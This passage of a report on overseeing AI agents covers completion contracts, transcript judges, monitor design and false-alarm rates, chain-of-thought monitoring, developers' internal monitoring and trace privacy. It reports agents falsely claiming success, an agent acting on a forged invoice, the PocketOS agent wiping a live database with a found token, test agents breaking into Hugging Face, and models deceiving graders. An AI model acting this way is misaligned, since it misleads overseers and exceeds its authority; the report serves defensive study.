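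Without the delay, 33 copies arrived in time and 23 failed or were late. Of the deletions, 40 succeeded and 16 didn't. The researchers then compared five ways of deciding whether a run had succeeded.

| Basis for the decision | Failed or late copies accepted (of 23) | Good copies not accepted (of 33) | Failed or late copies accepted, with delay (of 56) | Failed or late deletions accepted (of 16) |
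|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's report | 21 | 9 | 37 | 12 |
| No failed calls or service alarms | 14 | 1 | 47 | 11 |
| An AI judge reading the transcript | 0 | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| One reading of the state when the agent reports | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Readings until the deadline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is free of errors by definition, because it is the standard for judging the others.

Without the delay, 23 of the 56 copies went wrong, and agents accepted 21 of those (91%). With the delay, all 56 went wrong, and agents accepted 37 (66%). The paper also gives these false reports as shares of all runs, 21 of 56 and 37 of 56, which makes agents look less reliable with the delay because it ignores how many copies had gone wrong.

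At least 20 of the 21 false reports were already wrong when the agent made them, because a single reading at the moment of the report accepted only one of the 23 bad copies. Whether the agents knew about the deadline therefore hardly matters here.

In 20 of the 21 cases, the agents had read something back from the service before reporting success. Six found nothing at site B and reported success anyway. Five took the successful submission of the transfer as proof that the file had arrived, and four mistook the total size of a folder for the size of the file. In the other five cases the copy did arrive, but after the deadline (elsewhere the paper counts four). An instruction to "verify before reporting" would have helped little, because these agents were already checking, but badly.

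A single direct reading was nearly perfect for checking copying, but it accepted 9 of the 16 bad deletions. Orzechowski and colleagues don't explain why. One possible cause is that a reading taken after the deadline would accept a deletion that finished too late. Whatever the cause, operators shouldn't assume that a check that works for one task will work for its opposite.

### What happened when the contract was enforced

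With the contract in force, 109 of 112 copying runs ended with a verified copy and three ended as "unverified". Later readings contradicted none of the 109. All 56 runs without the delay succeeded, though 29 needed recovery after a failed first attempt. In the 56 runs with the delay, every first attempt missed the deadline, and 53 runs recovered. All 50 deletion runs also succeeded, not counting six that the researchers excluded because their setup had failed.

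Spending on the model rose by a modest 5% to 17% for the two models with recorded charges. The verifier used about a third of one processor core to monitor 100 contracts at once. Matching the recovery to the cause was worthwhile, because waiting alone would have completed at most 40 of the 56 runs without the delay.

Telling the agent the exact target, the condition and the deadline takes even less effort. In a separate comparison, this cut bad copies from 23 of 56 to 8 of 56. But the agents reported six of those eight as complete, so operators who give the agent this information still need the outside check.

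These results come from one service and two tasks, with conditions that are unusually easy to test. The later readings tested the same condition as the contract, which compares only the file's size, so a corrupted file of the right size would pass both. The experiment covered agents that make mistakes, but not agents that try to evade the check.

Like any final check, the contract runs too late to stop an action such as the October email, so operators also need to limit which tools the agent can use. During the experiment, such limits blocked 117 calls to tools that weren't part of the task, including 64 to an operation that could place the file another way.

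### Judges that read only the transcript

Having a second model read the transcript is easier than writing a contract because it needs no access to the service, but the transcript may not contain the decisive fact. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) gives the example of an agent that sends a slide deck to a company email group, as asked. The transcript looks routine, and only the group's membership list shows that one address belongs to an outsider.

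The agent being checked writes part of the transcript, including the confident closing message that sways judges. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* measured how often judge models rate a false success as more suspicious than a real one, where guessing would score 0.5. None of the five models scored above 0.65, even when the researchers removed the closing message or supplied the full task specification. In a second test, where the transcripts contained only software calls, the judges took long sequences of calls as evidence of finished work, and the best score was 0.54.

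Those judges were older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The newer Claude Sonnet 5 judged the file-copying runs and made the opposite mistake. It accepted none of the 23 bad copies, but it also failed to accept 20 of the 33 good ones and all 40 good deletions, mostly because it couldn't decide. Being too cautious is better than accepting bad work, but a judge that never confirms a deletion can't be used to certify deletions. A stronger model may detect that evidence is missing, but it can't supply that evidence.

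Transcript judges do much better when the transcript contradicts the report. FaithDetector was built for this situation and caught most of the unfaithful claims in coding sessions. Such a judge could have caught the October overclaim, but it couldn't have discovered that the mail server later rejected the email.

### When a passing test checks the wrong thing

A program that can read the result directly is usually more accurate than an AI judge. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared both methods with human verdicts on 120 computer tasks. A program that read the state of the application matched the human verdict on 113 tasks, and an AI judge matched it on 95.

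But the program that checks the work may test something easier than what the user asked for. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) describes a task to write an archiving program in C that watches a folder for new log files and updates its records so that a crash can't corrupt them. The test checked for a running program with the right name, the expected output files and the right totals. A program in another language, with no protection against crashes, could have passed.

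Tests can also leave an agent's claim unchecked. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,262 changes that coding agents proposed to make software faster. Ordinary tests check whether a program still gives the right answers, but not how quickly, and only 11% of the changes came with a speed test. The researchers measured 30 changes that the projects had accepted. Eighteen delivered the claimed improvement, three fell short of it, and nine brought no significant gain or made the software slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed how the software handled inputs that no test covered.

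Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that programmers often write tests to confirm one particular change, so a correct solution that works differently may fail them.

Even a fair test leaves out much of what people want. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of well-known software projects to review 296 AI-written changes. Roughly half of the changes that passed the automated tests would not have been accepted. Some had poor style, while others broke other code or didn't fix the problem. METR adjusted for the reviewers' inconsistency, as they accepted only 68% of a set of human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The agents couldn't revise their work after feedback, and the newest dated from late 2025, so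 the share may be different now. Some gap will remain, because a test covers only what its author thought to include.

### Goals that resist a test

Completion contracts have the same limit. If the scan reader had read all 212 files in October, it would have fulfilled the contract, but supplier 418 would still have had a forger's bank details, because the condition didn't mention supplier records. The operator could add a condition that no supplier record may change. Checking this requires a copy of the records from before the job. *AgentProofBench* (2026) uses checkers of this kind, which compare the state before and after and return "pass", "fail" or "unknown". Nobody can list every side effect in advance, so it makes sense to start with those that would do the most damage.

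Other goals have no obvious condition to check. *Intelligent AI Delegation* distinguishes how hard a result is to verify from how subjective success is. A machine can easily check a mathematical proof, so it matters little who wrote it. Open-ended research is hard to check, so it needs a trusted agent or expensive supervision. A "compelling logo" is a matter of taste, so a person has to keep saying what they like. If the finance director asks for a good report on why costs rose in October, a program can confirm that the report exists, has a summary and quotes the right total, but not that its explanation is right.

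Part of the difficulty goes away if the contract accepts more than one outcome. The contracts in *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) list a class of acceptable outcomes, which can include a qualified refusal or passing the matter to a person. An agent that reported 203 reconciled invoices and asked the clerk about the other nine could then satisfy the contract. This seems valuable because it gives the agent an honest way to finish.

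It also helps to split the goal into parts that can be checked in different ways. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) uses records to determine what a shopping agent looked up and put in the cart, and uses an AI judge only to assess meaning and quality. For the director's report, a program could check the figures and a person could review the argument.

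*When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) requires an agent to support each value it claims with receipts from its tool calls. A program checks that every receipt exists, belongs to this task, records a successful call and covers the right item and dates. It then repeats the calculation and compares the result with the agent's answer. If the October contract required 212 amounts, the claim would have failed because the agent would have had only 203 receipts. The guarantee holds only if the contract specifies the right requirements and the receipts are accurate. A misread scan or a forged invoice would produce a valid receipt for a wrong amount, and the recalculated total would still match the agent's.

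**A second model with access to the files can check the claim.** In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave two models the same judging tasks with and without tools for inspecting the results. Access raised one model's F1 score from 59.0 to 72.4 and the other's from 64.5 to 77.3. These are large gains, but both models still made many mistakes. More rounds of inspection helped, but more reasoning effort didn't reliably help.

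*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds rules about what such a model may accept as evidence. Like the clerk's status record, its verifier separates observations, such as a reading of a file or database ("attested"), from the agent's own statements ("asserted"). An asserted statement can suggest where to look, but it can't show that a requirement has been met. The verifier needs two separate pieces of contrary evidence to declare a requirement unmet, and it abstains when the evidence is inconclusive. On phone tasks, it gave a verdict in 82% of runs, and 95% of those verdicts were right. On scientific software, it gave a verdict in only 70% of runs, and 92% were right. Across the tests, it rejected about 80% of false completion reports. A person still needs to review the runs without a verdict.

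Setia and colleagues found that giving the second model the transcript too can make it miss more. They tested whether judges could detect harm, rather than unfinished work, in 127 runs where an agent had caused some. A judge with only the transcript caught 60% of the cases, a judge with access only to the resulting files and records caught 78%, and at least one of the two caught 86%. A single judge with both kinds of evidence missed more than the judge without the transcript. On one set of tasks it also made about half as many checks, perhaps because the transcript seemed to answer the question. Two separate judges therefore look like the better design, though they raise more false alarms. On 86 harmless runs, the transcript judge raised 6 and the other judge 14, so together they would have flagged between 14 and 20 runs.

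**Human review of a random sample** can estimate how often the agent's reports are false. The reviewer compares each sampled report with the actual files. The estimate is rough unless the sample is large. If 6% of reports are false, a sample of 50 will contain no false ones about 5% of the time, so finding none in 50 doesn't establish that the rate is below 1%.

Random sampling is also a slow way to find false reports, since reading a tenth of all reports finds only about a tenth of the false ones. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* trained a simple program to pick out suspicious runs from patterns in their wording. When it flagged 10% of runs for review, those included 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best AI judge. Half of the flagged runs were fine, but that is tolerable if a person makes the final decision. The program did much worse when it moved from airline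 to retail tasks or back, until it had 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new setting. An operator could collect those labels from the random sample. Two people should read the reports whose quality is a matter of judgement, because METR's reviewers often turned down work that their own projects had accepted.

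## How do automated monitors decide what to flag?

Monitoring is less well defined than completion checking, which tests for a result specified in advance. A monitor is meant to detect problems anywhere in an agent's work, including kinds that nobody thought to specify. In the October job, the most important action to flag was D-9's change to supplier 418's bank details, which looked like any other successful step.

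### One action, from log entry to response

Suppose the finance-systems team had been running a monitor that morning. The change would have passed through six stages.

1. Capture: the harness records the tool call at 10:21:08, with the new bank details and the text that D-9 read just before.
2. First filter: a simple program drops actions that can hardly do harm, such as listing files, and passes on anything that touches payment details.
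3. Closer check: a language model gets the clerk's request, the change and the text D-9 had read. It replies that the clerk asked only for a reconciliation and that the new details came from a scanned invoice.
4. Alert: the monitor ranks the case as urgent because money is at stake, and notifies whoever is on duty.
5. Human review: the reviewer phones the supplier on a number already on file and learns that its bank details haven't changed.
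6. Response: the team restores the old details, holds payments to the supplier, withdraws D-9's authority and searches for other changes based on the same invoice.

Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview describes a similar response to serious cases among the company's own agents. Staff would undo the action, look for and undo any similar ones, then patch the security hole or the monitor. Changes to the model's training would come later.

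Each stage receives only what the previous stage passes on. If the first filter had treated supplier records as harmless, the language model would never have received the change, however good it was at spotting forgeries. The ranking at the alert stage is also easy to neglect. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) points out that without it, reviewers spend as much time on a minor oddity as on a critical failure.

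### Fixed rules, anomaly detection and language models

| Type of monitor | What it catches | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule, such as "flag any change to bank details" | Every recorded action that matches | Harm that nobody wrote a rule for, or the same action by another route | Almost nothing per action, plus staff time to keep the rules current |
| Anomaly detection, which compares activity with the usual pattern | Sudden changes, such as a jump in errors or spending | Harm that looks ordinary, or that was already there when the pattern was set | Little to run, but it needs a history of normal work and raises false alarms when the work changes |
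| Language-model classifier | Actions that conflict with the user's request, including ones nobody foresaw | Anything that depends on facts it can't see | A model call for each check, and some delay |

A fixed rule would have been enough to flag D-9's change. Anomaly detection probably wouldn't have flagged it, because one edit to one supplier record is normal on most working days. Anomaly detection is better at finding agents that are stuck or failing. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests tracking each agent's error rate and token use, the number of messages between agents, and the share of tasks that need a person's help. A surge in messages may mean that two agents are answering each other in a loop. Averages can hide such problems, because one agent's failures barely change the average for a hundred agents.

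Language models are the most flexible of the three and the most expensive. If each check uses 2,000 tokens, checking 100,000 actions a day takes 200 million tokens. A filter that sends only 2% of the actions to the model cuts this to 4 million. This saving is the main reason for using rules first and a model second, but the model can't catch anything the filter misses.

### Before the action, during the run or afterwards

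A monitor that checks an action before it runs can prevent the harm, but it delays every action it checks, and each false alarm interrupts legitimate work. A monitor that watches the run as it happens can stop the next action but not the one it flagged. Review after the run ends doesn't slow the agent, and it can use a stronger model, read the whole run and compare it with other runs. A false alarm at that stage takes up only the reviewer's time.

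People seldom watch agents live themselves. The developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) rarely watched their agents work and relied on reviewing the output, partly because they gave the agents small tasks. A person may not be able to follow a busy agent closely anyway, since agents write much faster than people read.

The PocketOS case shows the limits of reviewing an agent's actions afterwards. On 24 April 2026, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, was using the coding agent Cursor with the model Claude Opus 4.6. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system kept for testing, when it deleted the company's live database and the attached backups with a single command.

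Abdelwahab describes the incident for Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found an access token stored on the user's computer. The token was valid for everything in the account, so Railway's software carried out the deletion at once, as it would have for an engineer's script. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that Railway at first indicated it couldn't recover the data, but had restored it, apparently in full, by 27 April.

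The deletion took about nine seconds, so a review half an hour later could have explained it but not prevented it. A monitor that checked the run once a minute would have done no better. Only a check before the command ran could have stopped it, and even that could have failed if it covered only named tools, because the agent sent its request straight to Railway's API.

Railway responded by holding all deletions made through that interface for 48 hours, as its dashboard already did. The delay also makes later review useful again, since an alert that arrives after an hour leaves 47 hours to undo the deletion. In its April report, Anthropic likewise calls after-the-fact monitoring unsuitable for irreversible actions. Operators should therefore check irreversible actions in advance and leave most others for later review.

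Checks that can block an agent's actions have become more common since the summer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that checks for attempts by models to break out of a test environment. It blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has an "auto-review" mode in which a second model examines tool calls that need extra permissions. Such classifiers can outperform people, as in Anthropic's test with planted commands, and they can work without storing what they read.

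### Nine true alerts and a thousand false ones

Because harmful actions are rare, even an accurate monitor can raise mostly false alerts, which makes it frustrating to work with. Suppose agents take 100,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Each day it would raise 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones (99,990 × 0.01).

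In general, if *b* is the share of actions that are harmful, *c* the share of those that the monitor catches, and *f* the share of harmless actions that it flags, then

share of alerts that are true = *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

| False-alarm rate | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are true | Review time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | About 1,000 | 0.9% | 84 hours |
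| 0.1% | 9 | About 100 | 8.3% | 9 hours |

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the team would need more than ten full-time reviewers, who would find one real problem in every 112 alerts. At 0.1%, one person could almost keep up. Cutting false alarms tenfold helps far more here than raising the catch rate from 90% to 100%, which would add only one true alert a day.

Real base rates can be much lower. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview occasionally worked around obstacles in ways it shouldn't have. The company's monitors also found dishonesty about such actions, or attempts to make them harder to notice, in fewer than 0.0002% of completions (single model outputs), or one in 500,000. At that rate, a monitor with a 0.1% false-alarm rate would give reviewers about 500 false alerts for each true one. The reported rate counts only cases the monitors detected, so the true rate may be higher.

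A classifier usually gives each action a score, and the monitor flags any action that scores above a threshold the team has chosen. Suppose raising the threshold cuts false alerts from 100 a day to 10, but also cuts true alerts from 9 to 6. The team reviews 90 fewer false alerts a day but misses three more harmful actions. Catching each of those three would have meant reviewing 30 false alerts, which takes two and a half hours at five minutes each. That time is well spent if it stops a payment to a forger, but not if it catches a badly named file. It therefore makes sense to set a lower threshold for changes to bank details than for routine edits.

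Adding a second check reduces the reviewers' work but also loses some true alerts. If a stronger model removes 95% of the 1,000 false alerts and keeps 90% of the 9 true ones, the reviewers get about 50 false alerts and 8 true ones. Together, the two models catch 81% of harmful actions, although each catches 90% of those it reads.

The reviewers will also miss some harmful actions. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage inserted by a coding agent. Even when a monitor explicitly warned them, 56% accepted the malicious code. If the reviewers in this example dismissed true alerts that often, the whole system would stop fewer than four of the ten harmful actions. Trained reviewers with no deadline should do better, but Anthropic found that its staff had wrongly dismissed some flags as false positives when they reviewed flawed training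 environments.

### Actions alone, or the written reasoning too?

Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act. A monitor can read only the actions and their results, or it can read the chain of thought as well.

D-9's action alone is ambiguous because a supplier may really have changed banks. If its reasoning includes "the invoice asks me to update the payment details first", that shows the monitor that D-9 took its instructions from a document rather than from the clerk. Reasoning can also reveal a plan before the agent carries it out, which gives a blocking check more time.

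An elaborate plan should leave traces in an agent's chain of thought, which gives monitors a reason to read it. A model computes only a limited amount for each token it writes, so a long chain of steps has to pass through the text. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that the most capable models at the companies it studied could not carry out long chains of serial reasoning without a chain of thought. But the text may still be incomplete or inaccurate, and METR's evidence includes the companies' own observations of misleading reasoning. A simple harmful act, such as deleting a file, also needs little reasoning.

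After a security incident in July, OpenAI searched the reasoning and outputs of millions of training and evaluation runs. It reports that models trying to deceive automated graders were "highly explicit" about it in their reasoning. This is encouraging, but a search of the reasoning will mostly find models that wrote their intentions down. A stronger test would start with harmful actions found by other means and count how many of them the reasoning revealed.

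A model's reasoning can also mislead a monitor when the model seems to believe it. During a security test, Claude Mythos 5 recognised that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its environment were real. Anthropic wrote that the model "nonetheless convinced itself that it was still in a simulation" (quoted in a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). A monitor that accepted this explanation would have let the action through.

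Training may make a model's chain of thought less informative over time. If developers reward the model for how its reasoning looks, it may learn to write harmless-looking text while behaving as before. Anthropic tries to avoid this but found that it had accidentally trained on the chain of thought in a fraction of its runs. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month to fix this and other faults.

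Most operators can't read a model's full reasoning. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic has by default replaced its models' reasoning with a summary since Claude Opus 4, mainly to make it harder for competitors to train on. An outside company's monitor therefore reads the summary, while Anthropic's own can read the original.

A monitor should raise an alert when an agent's reasoning is suspicious, even if the action looks normal, but it shouldn't clear an action that looks dangerous just because the reasoning seems innocent.

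### How developers monitor their own agents

Some AI companies have published details of how they monitor the agents their own staff use. Most of this monitoring is offline, meaning a model reviews transcripts after the agent has acted and people examine what it flags.

Anthropic's August report, as rud.is summarises it, gives these rates for the company's internal traffic:

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share checked |
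|---|---|---|
| Outputs with extended reasoning, from common agent harnesses | Output only | All |
| Outputs with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Tool calls with significant effects, from common coding harnesses | Input and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Input and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Input and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

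A second stage removes false positives and sends about 50 transcripts a week to researchers. The table describes the system before an expansion that Anthropic reported on 31 August, which extended offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents.

Sampling at these rates is better at finding repeated behavior than single events. Suppose a monitor reads a quarter of all actions and catches 90% of the harmful ones it reads. It has a 22.5% chance of catching any one harmful action, but a 92% chance of catching at least one of ten independent ones. If it reads only 0.2% of actions, its chance of catching at least one of the ten is below 2%.

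Anthropic argues in its April report that a model that misbehaves would probably do so more than once. If a model has *n* independent opportunities to misbehave and takes each with probability 1/*n*, it maximizes its chance of misbehaving exactly once. That chance is (1 − 1/*n*)^(*n*−1), which falls towards 37% as *n* grows. For large *n*, the other 63% consists of about 37% in which the model never misbehaves and 26% in which it does so at least twice. So when the model misbehaves at all, it does so only once about 58% of the time. The argument is more convincing for a model that misbehaves often and doesn't try to limit itself.

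OpenAI reports much higher coverage. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites the company's claim that its monitoring misses less than 0.1% of traffic. Such percentages depend on what counts as traffic. OpenAI acknowledges that its monitoring of reasoning had focused more on internal coding than on research work, where the July incident happened.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) combines several companies' review rates and delays into one description. In that description, people review tens of cases a week, and where it states a delay, a case reaches them about 30 minutes after the interaction ends.

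Work outside the monitored channels can go unnoticed for much longer. The earliest of Anthropic's evaluation incidents happened in April and went undetected for about three months, according to Casar's office. The company began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic says that until then it had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, and only after the evaluations had run. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) asks how the company can be confident that its monitors would notice serious misbehaviour when they missed this.

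In another case that rud.is describes, subagents were running without any monitoring on a sensitive computing cluster when one deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but can't confirm this because there is no monitoring record.

Outsiders can't yet judge how well these systems work. Both companies test their monitors, but GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* finds gaps in what they publish. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag made-up attacks, but not how many of those attacks survive the later filters and reach a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had flagged independently, which means little if employees notice only obvious cases. GovAI wants companies to publish five things:

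- the share of outputs they monitor, for each type of use
- the share of test attacks that reach human review
- the share of those that reviewers escalate
- the time from an attack to its detection
- evidence that the test attacks resemble real ones

An operator of any size could measure the same things by planting harmless test events. The tests would also help reveal when a monitor has stopped working, a failure that could otherwise be mistaken for a week with little to flag.

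Independent testing has found weaknesses in developers' monitoring, some of which the developers have since fixed. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed internal agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that the agents could plausibly have started running on a small scale without anyone's knowledge or permission, but couldn't have made such an operation hard to shut down. The companies took part voluntarily and could redact what they had shared or withdraw without public notice, so the published findings may be more favorable than the private ones.

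### Detection in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal test of their hacking ability. OpenAI's technical report gives enough detail to work out how long detection took (times are in UTC).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using internet access it shouldn't have |
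| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. On-call staff trace it to the hacking test and advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken over an internal service. They take it offline, and testing resumes on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a security incident |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A security tool at OpenAI raises another alert |
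| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion |

The alert came about eight days after the intrusion began, and stopping the test took another five and a half hours. By then Hugging Face had detected and stopped the activity on its own systems, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first statement.

More sensitive monitors would have solved only part of the problem. The alert on 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion, was correct, but the people who investigated it decided to let the test continue. OpenAI concedes that it could have responded sooner to some early signals.

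OpenAI is extending the monitoring of reasoning to training and evaluation runs, and aims to cover all work in which a model has access to tools. It also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also building a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers, and is defining who has the authority to stop a run.

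According to OpenAI, the current system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved the system after studying this incident, so the result is weak evidence of how it would handle the next one. The rule about pausing is probably the more important change. In June, staff could let the test continue without ruling out a real problem, but now they have to show that the alert is false. Since most alerts about rare events are false, the rule will interrupt a lot of legitimate research unless OpenAI reserves it for the most serious kinds of alert.

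## Who may see the record, and what should stay confidential?

When supplier 418 phones about its missing payment, it might reasonably ask for the log of the October job. The log would show that the bank details changed at the manufacturer's end and that the supplier wasn't involved. But it also contains the prices on more than 200 other invoices, some of them from the supplier's competitors, so the manufacturer can't simply send it.

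### What a full trace exposes

Google Cloud suggests that operators track an agent's prompts and responses, the data it exchanges with its tools, and its reasoning. For the October job, that would include the names and bank details of suppliers, some of whom are probably self-employed. It would also include negotiated prices, which are trade secrets. If the recorder copies whole requests, the trace would contain the token that gives access to the firm's bank records.

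A trace also reveals what people intend to do. Suppose the clerk asks the agent which suppliers would tolerate being paid a month late. The firm hasn't delayed any payments yet, but anyone who reads the prompt learns that it may be short of cash.

The record also shows the clerk's habits, including when they start work, what they need help with, and how long they look at a draft before approving it. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, so their traces could describe about half of a normal working week.

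### Documented leaks

Secrets often get into a record by accident. For example, a tool prints its settings, including a password, to help a programmer debug. The harness passes this output to the model as the tool's result, and the recorder copies it into the trace.

Flaws in recording software can also expose confidential data. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-15737* (2026), an entry in a Spanish database of security flaws, describes one in Amazon's toolkit for building agents. Two versions wrote every prompt and complete response, unmasked, into OpenTelemetry spans. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-15737* explains that anyone with permission to read the logs could read the conversations until operators upgraded to version 1.5.1. In the same month, OSV's *CVE-2026-44934* (2026) reported that SUSE's Rancher AI Agent could write access keys and model responses to its log files when detailed logging was on. Both entries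 describe possible exposure, which is weaker evidence of harm than a known theft.

Access controls can fail completely. According to OECD's *AI Toy Company Exposes 50,000 Children's Chat Logs Due to Security Flaw* (2026), the toy company Bondu left children's conversations with its toy on a web portal that anyone with a Gmail account could open. The toy only chats, but an agent's log would have been just as exposed and would probably also have contained passwords.

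A trace may contain secrets that its owner can't see. The main model companies return a model's reasoning as encrypted text, which the user's software stores and sends back with the next request. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, found a way to read this text and applied it to 6,708 agent sessions that people had published online. In 328 of them (4.9%), the hidden reasoning included at least one sensitive item. Real users' sessions contained 62 access keys and 33 passwords, among other things. After the researchers told the companies, they could no longer carry out the attack.

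Most of these secrets also appeared in the visible conversation, which was missing only 64 of the 704 items from real users' sessions. Some of those 64 may have come from the model's memory, and users may have deleted others from the visible text before publishing. The agent often put secrets in its hidden reasoning when asked to clean up the session, because it would list what it had to remove. A language model judged which items were sensitive, so the counts are approximate.

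### The case for wide visibility

People harmed by an agent often have no record of their own. Supplier 418, for example, never dealt with the agent. Without the manufacturer's log, it can't show that the change happened at the manufacturer and not in its own accounts department. If the manufacturer alone decides who reads the log, it can withhold the parts that make it look careless.

Some harms are visible only to someone who can compare many records. Chan and colleagues give the example of agents that screen job applicants, interview them and decide whom to hire. A bias that looks like chance in one company's records may be obvious across a hundred companies. Price-fixing involves at least two agents, so one firm's log may show nothing suspicious.

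There are precedents for demanding this much. Companies open their accounts to auditors, and governments answer freedom of information requests, because people who delegate power need some way to check how others use it. The US regulator of futures markets collects identifying information about traders above a certain size so that it can add up their positions across brokers. It would be odd to ask less of an agent trading on the same scale.

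### The case for restraint

If agents do most of what a person used to do, a record of the agents is close to a record of the person. Chan and colleagues point out that it is also easier to collect, because the activity passes through one deployer. A government that wanted to know who had been asking about abortion clinics or trade unions would need to approach only a few companies. Even a well-meaning regulator has to store the records it collects and can lose them.

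Firms have reasons for secrecy other than hiding mistakes. A competitor could learn the manufacturer's costs from its invoices and copy its working methods from its instructions to its agents.

Logs are also useful to attackers. A forger who read the October trace would learn that changes to supplier records go through without review. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) warns that when agents share records of their failed plans, an eavesdropper can build a profile of the whole team's abilities and weaknesses. *The AI Observability Leak* (2026), a blog post, calls every hosted tracing service "a soft target", because its purpose is to keep full prompts and tool arguments in searchable form. The post bases this claim on how such services work, but the leaks above make it easy to believe.

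The two cases conflict less than they seem to. The supplier needs someone to be able to open the relevant record when there is a good reason, but that doesn't require giving many people constant access to the whole record. How much the record should contain is still disputed, since even a well-guarded record can leak.

### Two dials

Chan and colleagues suggest limiting both how much detail a party sees (granularity) and how many records it may open (quantity). The information can be aggregated (only totals and averages), de-identified (individual records without names) or identifiable. The party might get all the records, those that match an approved search, or only particular records that it has requested with a compelling reason. They recommend giving each party the least detail and the fewest records that let it do its legitimate job, and suggest that a third party could decide on requests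 for a named person's records.

Suppose a payments agent sends £3,940 to supplier 418 two days after the reconciliation, and the money goes to the forger's account. The settings might look like this.

| Party | What it should see of the payment | Detail | Records it may open |
|---|---|---|---|
| User (the clerk) | Payee, amount, invoice and approval, with a warning that the bank details are two days old | Identifiable | The clerk's own jobs |
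| Operator (the finance-systems team) | The full trace, with passwords and keys masked | Identifiable | All runs of the firm's agents |
| Deployer (the accounting-software company) | That the payment tool ran, under which rule, and whether a monitor flagged it | De-identified | All customers' runs at this level, and the contents of one run if the customer asks for help |
| Receiving bank (where the forger has an account) | Payer, payee's name, account, amount, and that an agent sent it | Identifiable | Payments into its own accounts |
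| Regulator | Totals of agent payments and reported fraud | Aggregated | The full record of this payment, on request and with a reason |

Each party can notice something that the others can't. Even without the invoice, the receiving bank can see that the account holder's name doesn't match the supplier's, or that five firms' agents have started paying the same new account. The deployer could notice that three customers changed a supplier's details just before a payment, without knowing who the suppliers are. Only the operator can connect the payment to the forged invoice.

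The operator has high settings on both dials, so it needs a different kind of check, such as a log of who has opened which trace. Others would set some of these limits differently. A regulator, for example, could argue for identifiable records of all very large payments, as in futures markets. De-identification also protects people less than the word suggests, since removing the clerk's name does little to hide their identity if the firm has only one clerk.

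The supplier isn't in the table, although it has lost the most. It needs the entries about its own account and a statement of when its details changed and whose authority the agent used, but it doesn't need the trace.

### Keeping less in the record

Some recorders, such as VS Code Copilot's, save no prompts, tool arguments or results unless someone turns on content recording. This default is the safest option for privacy but the worst for the finance-systems team, which could not open the invoice that led to D-9's change. For risky actions, it is better to keep the contents in a separate store that fewer people can open. The Amazon flaw shows why teams should check what a recorder actually saves instead of relying on its settings.

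Redaction software can mask sensitive details before storing a record. Passwords and keys are relatively easy to mask because many have a recognisable format, but personal circumstances are much harder. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested small language models by having them summarise 100 invented medical conversations with instructions to leave out personal information. Claude Haiku 3's summaries still gave the disease in 49% of cases and the person's gender in 53%. The other three models' summaries gave the disease in 39% to 73% of cases. These are small and mostly old models, but an operator would use cheap models to redact millions of records.

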